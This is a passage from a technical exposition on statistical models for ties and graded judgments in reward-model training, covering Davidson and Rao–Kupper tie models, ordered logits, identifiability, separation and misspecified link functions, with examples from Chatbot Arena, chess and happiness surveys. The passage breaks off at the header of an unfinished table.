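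If the players had drawn 320 games instead of 32, Davidson's estimate would still be 1.39, while the Rao–Kupper estimate would fall to 0.73 and the half-win estimate to 0.13. Edwards considers Davidson's estimate undesirable, since players who nearly always draw seem close in strength. He proposes first estimating strengths, counting draws as half-wins, and then estimating how prone the players are to draw.

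His objection applies mainly to a pair in isolation, where τ can be fitted to any number of draws. A reward model uses the same τ for many pairs. If the other pairs fix τ at 2, Davidson's estimate for the players with 320 draws falls to 0.27. Whether it should fall depends on why they draw so often, which we can't determine from the results of one pair.

### When judges have to choose

Liu, Ge and Zhu ask what happens when judges would like to declare a tie but the form doesn't allow it. They assume that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A developer who then fits the Bradley–Terry model gets, with unlimited data,

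fitted Δ = Δ + log [(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ))]

where ν = e^α. The logarithm has the opposite sign to Δ, so every difference shrinks, by at most log [(1 + ν²)/2ν]. With α = 0.5 the effect is small, and a difference of 1 becomes 0.94. With ν = 5, equally good responses would tie two thirds of the time, and a difference of 1 becomes 0.58. Random choices have the same effect on average as half-wins, so the first of these values matches the half-win entry in the table.

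The shrinkage depends on the assumption that judges choose at random. A judge whose impression falls in the tie zone usually still leans slightly one way. If judges follow that lean, they prefer the first response whenever their impression is above zero, which happens with probability σ(Δ). The Bradley–Terry model is then exactly right, and forced choices cause no bias. HelpSteer2's rule of choosing the shorter response in the tie zone instead builds a preference for brevity into the rewards.

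Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for the shrinkage, but as they describe it, it would increase the shrinkage. It enlarges the network's reward difference before putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is lowest when the enlarged difference matches the shrunken one implied by the labels, so the network's own difference has to be smaller still. With ν = 5 and a true difference of 1, the network would learn 0.33 with the correction, compared with 0.58 without it. A correct version would shrink the network's difference before computing the loss.

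The tests of the correction could not reveal this problem, because they measured only which response came out ahead, not by how much. One test used a 160-million-parameter language model trained on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO). The model ordered 53.3% of test pairs correctly without the correction and 60.4% with ν = 5. These percentages are consistent with 128 and 145 correct answers on a test set of 240 pairs. If so, the difference of 17 is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two models' mistakes are independent. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one language-model judge and 53.7% according to another.

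### Training on tied pairs

HH-RLHF contains no ties, so Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. This fourfold gap shows that judges can differ widely on what counts as a tie, even with identical instructions.

They then compared ordinary DPO with a Rao–Kupper version on datasets with different shares of ties. The Rao–Kupper version did better as the share rose, and it won well over half of the comparisons when the data contained only ties. The ties-only result shows that forcing a winner on tied pairs does harm, but it doesn't show that models can learn from ties. DPO starts from a model whose reward differences are all zero, where the slope of the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie is also zero, so training only on ties leaves the model unchanged. The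 comparison was in effect between an untrained model and one trained to prefer arbitrary winners.

Chen and colleagues tested the same idea with more data and more informative measurements. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. They also trained a summarisation model, using an earlier DPO model to find the closest pairs.

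Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made the models worse. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, which also used the tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the original model.

The effect of the tied pairs is clearest in the reward differences on new Chinese–English pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these differences for the weakest KL penalty Chen and colleagues reported.

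| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Without ties in training, the model typically gave one of two nearly equal translations a reward many points higher than the other. A difference of 13 implies near-certainty about which is better. Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model when judges sometimes disagree, but here an automatic metric picked every winner and the training pairs came from the two extremes, so nothing in the data limits the size of the reward difference Δ. In the soft-label experiment described earlier, Liu, Pan and colleagues found similar overconfidence in reward models trained without ties.

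The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions distinguished clear pairs from tied ones about equally well, with 73.1% and 73.8% correct. However, the tied pairs were constructed to be nearly equal, so the experiment covers only the case that the models fit best. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu, Ge and Zhu compared their tie models with the simplest alternative, a soft label of 0.5.

### Ties in 1.4 million chatbot comparisons

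Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard where users compare the answers of two chatbots, is a large source of human-judged ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,374,996 of its comparisons among 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of those comparisons were ties. The leaderboard's own method counted a tie as half a win.

With a single tie parameter for all chatbots, the Rao–Kupper model had a log score of 1.0095 and Davidson's model 1.0100 (lower is better). The gap per comparison is tiny, but it adds up to nearly 700 units of log-likelihood over the whole dataset, and the two models have the same number of parameters. Rao–Kupper also predicted slightly better when Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest.

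Neither model predicted well how often particular chatbots tie with each other. Ameli and colleagues therefore let the tie parameter vary between pairs. Fitting a separate parameter for every pair would require 3,455 parameters, so they computed each pair's parameter from numbers assigned to its two chatbots. With 20 numbers per chatbot, the typical error in the Rao–Kupper model's count of ties for a pair fell from 103.5 to 16.8 on the data used for fitting. On held-out data the error hardly fell, from 67.4 to 66.4, because the model had overfitted. With 10 numbers per chatbot, the held-out error fell to 32.1. Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but their tables show a sixfold reduction at best, and about a twofold one on new data.

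Tie rates therefore depend on which chatbots are answering, not only on the gap between their scores. The leaderboard changed little, since the top chatbots kept their places under every statistical model that Ameli and colleagues examined. The choice of tie model matters more for estimating the size of the differences between chatbots than for ranking them.

### When strong players draw more

Equally matched chess players draw more often when both are strong, because strong players make fewer mistakes. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, found this pattern in 19,453 games from international tournaments, after allowing for the difference between the players' ratings.

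His model replaces Davidson's constant τ with one that depends on the players' average strength m:

τ = e^(β₀ + β₁m)

If β₁ is positive, stronger pairs draw more often. Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open between 2006 and 2019, with an extra term for the advantage of playing white, and estimated β₁ at 0.12 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.14). Ignoring that advantage, two average players draw 23.8% of their games, and two players each about 350 rating points stronger draw 28.4%.

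The effect is far larger in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may use chess engines. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), Glickman analysed 392,658 such games. The fitted draw rate for evenly matched players rises from 41.6% at a rating of 1500 to 95.0% at 2500. The International Correspondence Chess Federation has used the resulting rating system since 2023, but with parameters adjusted by hand to give draw rates of 60% and 80%. Its officials expected members to reject the fitted version, which rated many top players above 3000.

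Half-win counting can badly distort differences when τ varies. With these fitted draw rates, it shrinks a true difference of Δ = 1, or about 174 rating points, to 0.58 for two players whose average rating is 1500 and to 0.05 for two whose average is 2500. For close pairs, it multiplies Δ by one minus the draw rate of equal players. In a reward model, this factor would differ from pair to pair, so tuning the KL penalty could not correct the error.

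Discarding draws avoids this distortion because in Glickman's model, as in Davidson's, τ cancels when we look only at decisive games, no matter what τ depends on. But at a 95% draw rate, only one game in twenty remains.

Glickman's formula would not apply directly to reward models. Pairs of good answers to easy prompts and pairs of bad answers may both tie often, so the tie rate need not rise steadily with average quality. The average reward is also hard to compare across prompts, because the rewards for each prompt include an unknown constant specific to that prompt.

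### Separating whether a judge decides from which way

A more flexible approach models the decision to state a preference separately from the direction of the preference. Davidson's model already has this form. The direction follows the Bradley–Terry model, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (October 2026) gives the probability that the judge decides at all:

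P(judge decides) = σ(log(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)) − log τ)

The Rao–Kupper model does not split this way, because its threshold affects both whether judges decide and which way they decide.

The 2026 paper applies a similar model to language-model judges that compare two texts, such as job applicants' cover letters, and list the features on which the texts differ. Each feature has its own Δ, and the judge either names the stronger text on that feature or doesn't mention the feature. The probability of a mention is σ(log(e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) + γ), where γ is the judge's general tendency to mention that feature. The estimates of γ correspond to values of τ that differ by a factor of about a hundred between features. The judge usually doesn't mention a given feature, which may mean only that the feature didn't seem worth mentioning.

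The model also handles order bias better than older extensions of Davidson's model. If judges favour the text they read first, those extensions make ties most common when the second text is slightly better. In the 2026 model, order affects only the direction of a preference, so ties remain most likely when the texts are equal. However, its log-likelihood may have several local peaks, whereas the Davidson and Rao–Kupper log-likelihoods have only one.

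A related experiment tested how much the differences between two texts affect whether a judge leaves a feature unmentioned. Four language models compared student essays from two collections, choosing the better essay and naming its strengths. A predictive model that used the estimated differences between essays predicted which features the judges would mention better than one that used only how often each judge mentions each feature. It reduced squared error by between 3% and 23%, so the judges' habits explained most of what the predictive models could predict. Human annotators may behave differently when they choose between a tie and a preference.

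For a reward model, the split gives a loss with two parts: −log P(tie) or −log P(no tie), whichever occurred, for every pair, and −log σ(Δ) for each stated preference, with Δ measured in the preferred direction. The developer's main choice is how freely γ may vary. With one γ for the whole dataset, every tie counts as evidence that the two rewards are close. With a separate γ for every pair, ties have no influence on Δ, just as if they had been discarded. One γ per annotator is a middle option that lets the model discount ties from people who give them often, provided that each annotator has graded enough pairs to estimate it.

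## When can reward differences be recovered from graded judgments?

Most of the models described so far estimate quantities besides the rewards, such as thresholds, tie rates and annotators' habits. Adding these is safe only if their effects can still be separated from those of the reward difference Δ in the data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if, under the model's assumptions, only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the data. If two sets of rewards give every grade the same probability on every pair, no amount of data is enough to distinguish them.

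### What comparisons never reveal

Pairwise judgments never identify the overall level of reward for a prompt, because a constant added to both responses' rewards cancels in the difference. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. She adds that we can combine two studies of beverages only if at least one drink appears in both. Each prompt in a preference dataset is a separate study in this sense, since no response answers two prompts.

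The unit of reward is not identified either. If the judges' noise has scale s, the ordered logit becomes

P(Z ≥ k) = σ((Δ − ζ_k) / s)

Doubling the rewards, the thresholds and s leaves every probability unchanged. Setting s = 1 is a convention that makes the noise the unit of measurement. If a company trains its annotators to judge more consistently, all the estimated differences grow, although the responses being compared are the same. Noise that affects both responses equally, such as an annotator's good mood, does not affect the choice. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that for this reason Thurstone's model gives the same predictions whether or not the reactions to different items are correlated.

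### Which responses have to meet

Reward differences among the responses to a prompt can be recovered only if comparisons link all the responses, directly or indirectly. If judges have compared A with B and B with C, the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences A − B and B − C. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, attributes the minimum requirement to Maurice Kendall: if the items can be split into two groups with no comparisons between them, there is no basis for ranking one group against the other.

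A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt and one comparison between them. The missing comparisons between prompts matter little, because they affect only each prompt's overall reward level, which cancels in reinforcement learning. The missing comparisons within a prompt are more serious, because during training the language model will write new responses that no annotator has compared with anything. Only the reward network's shared parameters connect these responses to the data.

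The reward models that Afsharrad and colleagues trained show how this connection works. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, h, and a final layer multiplies them by weights w and adds up the results. The reward difference is then

Δ = w · (h₁ − h₂)

If h were fixed, each pair would give one equation for the same w. The weights would be identified if the vectors h₁ − h₂ spanned all 4,096 dimensions, which takes at least 4,096 pairs. HelpSteer3 has about ten times as many. But training also changes h, so this argument doesn't guarantee identification for the whole network. It also assumes that the same weights apply to every prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a poem and a computer program each a lead of 2 over their rivals. No annotator compared the two, so treating these leads as equal depends on that assumption and on equal noise.

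### If the link function is unknown

So far we have assumed that the noise is logistic. Suppose instead we know only that the probability of preferring the first response is F(Δ), where the link function F is some increasing function with F(0) = ½. If 80% of judges prefer A to B, then A is better, but Δ could be any positive number.

Judgments on several pairs constrain the reward differences more than judgments on one pair. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson (unrelated to R. R. Davidson of the tie model) and the economist Jacob Marschak define a utility function by requiring that a larger choice probability always correspond to a larger difference in utility. Suppose 80% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The gap between A and B is then larger than the gap between B and C, whatever curve relates differences to probabilities.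 If we set C to 0 and A to 1, B can be anywhere between 0 and ½. Three responses give only three differences to put in order, but ten give 45, and the resulting inequalities confine each response's utility to a much narrower range.

With enough responses the room disappears. If we can find a response B that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C, then B is exactly halfway between them for any F. We can then find the halfway points between A and B and between B and C, and continue until the scale is as fine as we like. Gérard Debreu gave general conditions for this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report them, there are three:

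1. If one response beats A 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, then for every percentage in between there is a response that beats A that often.
2. If P(a beats b) ≥ P(c beats d), then P(a beats c) ≥ P(b beats d). This is called the quadruple condition.
3. P(a beats c) depends continuously on P(a beats b) and P(b beats c).

The quadruple condition is additivity in another form, since u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). When all three conditions hold, the utilities are unique up to their zero point and unit.

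The comparisons then also determine the link function. Yellott proves that two link functions can make the same predictions for all pairs only if one is a stretched version of the other. With the 80% and 70% above, logistic noise implies that 90.3% of judges prefer A to C, normal noise implies 91.4%, and a model in which F is the cumulative curve of the sharply peaked Laplace distribution implies 88%. We would need nearly 3,000 judgments of A against C to distinguish the logistic model from the normal one, even if we knew the other two percentages exactly. But both models put B at about 0.38, so the choice between them hardly matters over this range.

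A finite set of responses never fully determines the shape of the noise distribution. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* considers experiments in which people choose their favourite from every subset of n alternatives. For any n, there are two different types of noise distribution that give the same probabilities for all such choices but different probabilities once there are n + 1 alternatives.

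This theory needs chains of comparisons, which datasets with one pair per prompt don't contain. It also fails when everyone agrees. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always prefer six cents to five cents and always prefer a large sum to nothing. Their definition would make these two differences in utility equal, which they call absurd, so they exclude choices that are certain. The choice between the two responses that differ only by a typing error is nearly certain.

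### What grades add

Each threshold turns the graded judgment into a separate yes/no experiment. The probability that the grade is at least +1 is F(Δ − ζ₁), and the probability that it is +3 is F(Δ − ζ₃). The experiments share Δ and the curve F, which makes it possible to measure equal steps without a chain of responses.

In the running example, 37.8% of judges give a pair with Δ = 0 a grade of at least +1. Suppose that for a second pair, on another prompt, 37.8% of judges give a grade of +3. Then F(Δ′ − ζ₃) = F(Δ − ζ₁), and because F is increasing,

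Δ′ = Δ + (ζ₃ − ζ₁)

The second difference is larger than the first by exactly the distance between the two thresholds, whatever the noise distribution. For the second pair, 88.1% of judges give at least +1. If 88.1% of judges give a third pair +3, its difference is larger than the second by the same distance. We can therefore use this distance as a common unit for reward differences across prompts, provided that judges use the same thresholds and have the same noise on every prompt.

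If F is logistic, we can test the proportional-odds property by comparing thresholds. The log-odds of P(Z ≥ k) are Δ − ζ_k, so for any two grades k and l,

log-odds of P(Z ≥ k) − log-odds of P(Z ≥ l) = ζ_l − ζ_k

The reward difference cancels, so the gap must be the same for every pair. In the running example, the gap between "at least +1" and "+3" is always 2.5. Suppose instead that judges follow the adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes, and give the same grades as before at Δ = 0. With Δ measured in that model's own unit, the gap is 2.5 at Δ = 0, 2.67 at Δ = 2 and 3.88 at Δ = 4. Because the gap changes little until Δ is large, the test needs lopsided pairs. With one grade per pair, a developer can still run the test approximately by grouping new pairs with similar predicted differences and comparing the gap across groups.

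The same gap also shows differences in noise that yes/no labels can miss. For example, if one pair has Δ = 1 and half the usual noise, and another has Δ = 2 and the usual noise, 88% of judges prefer the first response in both pairs, so a yes/no dataset cannot distinguish them. But 26.9% of judges give the second pair a grade of +3, compared with 1.8% for the first. The gap in log-odds is 5 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Grades could therefore identify the small difference and small noise of the typing-error pair, if the noise can vary in the model and the thresholds stay fixed.

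### How much more a graded judgment is worth

Even when yes/no labels identify Δ, grades estimate it more precisely. The Fisher information in one judgment is the average squared slope of its loss. For the ordered logit with known thresholds, this works out as

information = (1 − Σ P(Z = z)³) / 3

where the sum runs over all the grades. With two outcomes it reduces to σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). At Δ = 0, the cubes of the seven probabilities in the running example add up to 0.035, so the information is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for a yes/no choice. No scale can exceed ⅓, the value for a judge who reports the exact impression, so seven grades already come close to the maximum.

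| True Δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, yes/no | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Information, seven grades | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Yes/no judgments worth as much as 100 graded ones | 129 | 162 | 295 | 621 | 1,136 |

For close pairs, asking judges how strong their preference is adds little information. At Δ = 2, 88% of judges agree on the direction, so another yes/no answer is mostly predictable, but the grades still vary between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A graded judgment then gives about as much information as three yes/no judgments. This advantage keeps growing until Δ is well past the highest threshold, where nearly everyone gives +3 and both kinds of label carry little information.

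These figures assume that judges follow the ordered logit and that the thresholds are known. The second assumption is reasonable for a large dataset, because all pairs share the thresholds. With only three graded judgments of a single pair at Δ = 2, the standard error is roughly 1, half the difference itself, so a reward model has to pool many pairs to be precise.

### When the estimates run off to infinity

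A reward difference Δ can be identified and still have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate in a particular dataset. If five judges all prefer the first response, the likelihood σ(Δ)⁵ keeps increasing as Δ grows, so no finite value maximises it. Statisticians call this problem separation. Unlike a lack of identification, it goes away with enough data, because some judge will eventually prefer the second response.

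Sports leagues regularly produce results for which the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimates. The Detroit Lions did not win a game in the 2008 National Football League season, so their estimated strength is minus infinity. Yan explains that finite estimates exist only if, however we divide the teams into two groups, some team in each group has beaten a team in the other. He therefore adds a small number ε of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair that met. In one of his examples, competitor 1 beat competitor 4 in their only meeting, and the estimated lead Δ is 6.9 with ε = 0.001 but 0.4 with ε = 2. The ranking of all four competitors is the same for every ε he tries. In such cases the data determine only the order, because the size of the differences depends on the ε the statistician chooses.

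Grades between the two extremes prevent this only while the thresholds are fixed, because the likelihood of a single +2 then peaks at a finite Δ. The theorem behind the threshold penalty of Afsharrad and colleagues shows how the problem returns when the network learns the thresholds too. Suppose that some setting of the network and thresholds puts every training pair's Δ inside the interval for its grade, which is a stricter condition than picking the right winner in every pair. Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number c > 1 keeps every Δ in its interval but moves it further from the edges. The noise stays the same size, so every observed grade becomes more probable.

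For a pair with grade +2 in the middle of its interval, the running example gives the following values.

| Multiplier c | Δ | Interval for +2 | Probability of +2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 to 3 | 35.8% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 63.5% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 15 to 30 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The loss approaches zero as c grows, so no finite solution minimises it. The limit is, in effect, a model in which judges make no errors. If a pair's Δ lies outside its interval, its loss eventually grows in proportion to c, which keeps the scale finite in ordinary data. This happens when two annotators grade the same pair +1 and +3, because any Δ lies outside at least one of the intervals. Neighbouring grades such as +1 and +2 don't have this effect, because Δ can lie on the threshold between them.

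Disagreement between annotators is therefore useful, because conflicting grades can fix the unit of reward. HelpSteer2's cleaning removes these conflicts by replacing several annotators' grades with a single number. A network large enough to memorise the remaining grades then meets the theorem's condition. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their thresholds grew without bound when they trained without a penalty.

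In separated data their penalty, λ Σ ζ_k², sets the scale. A simplified case shows how. Suppose there are only three outcomes, with thresholds at ±α, and the network can fit each pair separately. It gives the responses in each of n tied pairs equal rewards, and the decided pairs, with ever larger differences, add almost nothing to the loss. The best threshold then satisfies

α sinh α = n / (4λ)

where sinh α = (e^α − e^(−α))/2. With 1,000 ties and λ = 2.5, α is 3.9. With λ = 0.025 it is 7.8. The thresholds, and any reward differences confined between them, double in size although the judgments are the same. Tuning the KL penalty can correct a common factor, but the differences within a grade are lost as well: a network this flexible puts every pair with a grade of +2 at the same point, the middle of the interval.

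Afsharrad and colleagues also say that the penalty ensures a finite optimum. This is right for the thresholds, but whether the rewards stay finite depends on the network, because the penalty doesn't apply to them and the interval for +3 has no upper edge. If the network can raise Δ for one "much better" pair without affecting the others, the loss for that pair keeps falling as Δ grows, however small the thresholds are. Penalizing the rewards, or keeping several annotators' grades separate, would address this more directly.

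### Can ordered labels support claims about size?

Economists have long debated whether answers on an ordered scale can provide any information about amounts. The traditional view, ordinalism, holds that choices reveal only a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) review the work of Patrick Suppes, who argued against ordinalism partly on the basis of choice probabilities, and cautiously defend the possibility of deriving measurable utility from choices.

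Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that surveys asking people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy" almost never identify which of two groups is happier on average. The usual method is an ordered probit, with happiness in place of the judge's impression. Suppose it gives group A a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so that A looks happier. If true happiness is e^h, where h is the probit's scale, every person gives the same answer as before, but the means become 2.72 for A and 3.08 for B. The ranking reverses, and nothing in the answers shows which scale is right. A rescaling like this can reverse the ordered probit's ranking unless the two groups have the same variance.

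RLHF seems to face the same problem, because it averages rewards over prompts. Suppose a change to the language model raises the reward by 1 on each of three prompts and lowers it by 2 on a fourth, for a total of +1. If the true value of a difference were its square, with the sign kept, the total would be 3 − 4 = −1.

Reward differences must add, which gives pairwise judgments a constraint that happiness surveys lack. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. Squaring these differences gives 1, 1 and 4, which no three rewards can produce. Additivity therefore rules out every rescaling of Δ except a change of unit, as in Debreu's result. This holds only if the data or the network link several responses to the same prompt and the noise is equal across prompts. The equal-noise condition is the counterpart of Bond and Lang's condition on variances.

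Even then, the choice of scale remains open, because the Bradley–Terry model fits equally well whether it is written with differences between rewards r or ratios between strengths λ = e^r. Raising r from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal gains in reward, but the gains in strength are 1.7 and 4.7. Pairwise judgments and a probability model of the judges can't settle which of the two quantities a developer should average over prompts, because that depends on a judgment about what matters.

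Defenders of happiness research have replied in several ways. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scales come to measuring amounts, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examine what a reversal requires. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as national income rose, the first about twice as fast as the second. If the three answers are equally spaced, average happiness fell as income rose. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", average happiness rose, but the rise was not statistically significant even with the most extreme spacing.

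Relabelling the answers could change the sign here only because income moved people towards the middle from both ends. If a change raises the share of people at or above every level of the scale, it counts as an improvement under every spacing of the levels. Similarly, under a threshold model for grades, a larger Δ raises P(Z ≥ k) for every k. We can therefore rank pairs by Δ without knowing the noise distribution, and Bond and Lang's objection applies only to the sizes of the Δ values.

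Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that people use response scales in a roughly linear way, which makes the extreme spacings needed for most reversals implausible. The uneven steps in the typewriter ribbon experiment suggest that this argument applies less well to verbal grades. Learning the thresholds avoids assuming equal steps but requires assuming a shape for the noise.

Additional data, such as the time people take to answer, could be used to test that shape. Liu and Netzer (2023) take this approach in *Happy Times*. An online survey experiment confirmed that people decide faster when their impression is further from the point of indifference. An answer within two seconds then implies a stronger impression than one that takes three, so response times act like extra thresholds whose positions don't depend on an assumed distribution. Liu and Netzer found support for the assumptions of the standard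 ordered models on some common survey questions but not others. Annotation software could record the same data for preference judgments, although annotators probably spend much of that time reading the two responses.

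## What happens when the assumed model is wrong?

The recovery results so far hold only if judges grade as the assumed model describes. If they don't, more data still brings the estimates to a definite value, but not to the true one. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood then converges to the member of the assumed family that is closest to the truth. For graded judgments, closeness means a small value of

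distance = Σ_pairs w Σ_z p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

where p(z) is the true probability of grade z for a pair, q(z) is the model's probability, and w is the pair's share of all the judgments. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the log score gets worse when we predict grades with q instead of p.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the yes/no version of this formula for the Bradley–Terry loss. If the model is right, it can match every pair at once and the weights w don't matter. A wrong model can't match them all, and the fit gives more weight to the pairs that the developer compared most often. Different sets of pairs can therefore lead to different rewards, as they did with the margin loss.

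Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated preferences that no Bradley–Terry model fits. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards kept approaching the predicted closest model. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the model was right.

White also showed that the usual significance tests are invalid under a wrong model, and he gave replacements that remain valid. These correct the stated uncertainty but don't change the estimate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead changes what is being estimated. It takes estimates of the preference probabilities for all pairs and finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, counting every pair equally. These scores are still a compromise, but the values being estimated no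 longer depend on how often people compared each pair.

### A wrong link function

For a single pair, a wrong link function changes the size of the estimated reward difference but not its sign, because any symmetric model gives a positive Δ when most judges prefer the first response. The order of several responses is also preserved if every pair is compared equally often, because the better response then wins more comparisons in total and the Bradley–Terry model ranks by total wins.

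With other sets of pairs, errors in the estimated reward differences can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose that each point of reward difference adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the true link is a straight line. Response A is 3.6 points above C, and 86% of judges prefer it. Response B is 2 points above D, which is 2 points above C, and 70% of judges prefer the higher-reward response in each of these pairs. B is therefore 4 points above C and should rank above A. The Bradley–Terry model estimates A's lead over C as log(86/14) = 1.82 and B's as 2 × log(70/30) = 1.69, so it ranks A above B. The model also fits all three percentages exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from these data.

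The choice between logistic and normal noise matters more for lopsided pairs than it did in the earlier examples, where it made little difference. If the noise is standard normal, a Bradley–Terry model fits true differences of 1, 2 and 3 as 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61, so the largest fitted difference is nearly four times the smallest when the true ratio is three.

A calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with actual choices, may not detect a wrong link, since a flexible network can match the probabilities by distorting the rewards. A better test is to collect all three comparisons among responses A, B and C, and check whether the fitted difference between A and C equals the sum of the fitted differences between A and B and between B and C. With grades, a developer can also use the earlier test of whether the gap in log-odds between two thresholds stays constant.

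One repair is to estimate the link. Christensen's software can fit a link with an adjustable shape. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the link is increasing. For each candidate language model, one of his methods finds the increasing link that best relates the model's implied reward differences to the choices. It then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. He proves that this converges to the best policy if, among other conditions, the noise has the same distribution for every pair and, in effect, the data connect at least three responses to a prompt, so that additivity can fix the scale.

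Most evidence that a wrong link does harm comes from simulations, where researchers know the true link. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most of the algorithms that assumed a logistic link did significantly worse when the true link was linear.

### Noise that varies between prompts

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when judges find some differences obvious and others hard to see, a ranking can be reversed even though the majority is right about every pair. In his example, response A has a reward of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. The flaw that puts C below B is easy to spot, but A's advantages are subtle. In a version with moderate preferences, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C.

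If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A, B and C by total wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, which averages 64%. The model therefore ranks B first, with fitted rewards of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. If the dataset contained twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, A would rank first.

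Xing proves that yes/no choices alone cannot separate a small reward difference from a large one that judges struggle to see. Grades can help if inattention makes judges' impressions more scattered, because the extra noise then shows up in the gap in log-odds between thresholds. If judges instead overlook an important difference, they will grade the responses as equal or nearly so, exactly as they would a close pair. This could easily happen with a subtle error in a medical answer. The only remedy then is better information, for example from a specialist who checks a sample of the pairs.

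A developer can address the first pattern by letting the noise depend on the type of prompt, as Christensen's software allows. The noise can also vary by annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests models of this kind, including one in which annotator u prefers the first response with probability Φ(γ_u Δ). An annotator with γ_u near zero chooses almost at random, and their choices have little influence in the model.

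Large differences in noise between people are well documented in perception, but less so in judgments of text. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true difference to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. As in Liu and Netzer's survey, people answered faster when the difference was larger, taking 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. In MultiPref, a dataset of language-model comparisons, however, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found response time to be a poor guide to preference strength, as reported in *ResponseRank*. They suggest that annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the relationship.

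### Annotators who use the scale differently

Two annotators can agree about the rewards and still give different grades because they use the scale differently. Psychometricians call these habits response styles. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) describes people who favour the end points of a scale, the middle categories, or only one side. In a threshold model, an annotator who favours extreme grades has thresholds close to zero.

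Suppose two annotators share the same rewards and the same logistic noise but have different thresholds. The narrow annotator's are ±0.25, ±0.75 and ±1.5, and the wide annotator's are ±0.75, ±2.25 and ±4.5. Their averages are the thresholds of the running example. Each annotator grades very many pairs with true differences of 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers, and a developer fits one ordered logit to all the grades. The fitted thresholds are about ±0.49, ±1.44 and ±2.54.

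The first row of the table gives the fitted reward differences. The other two rows use the same pooled thresholds and give the best-fitting difference for a pair that only one annotator has graded.

| Who graded the pair | True Δ = 1 | True Δ = 2 | True Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
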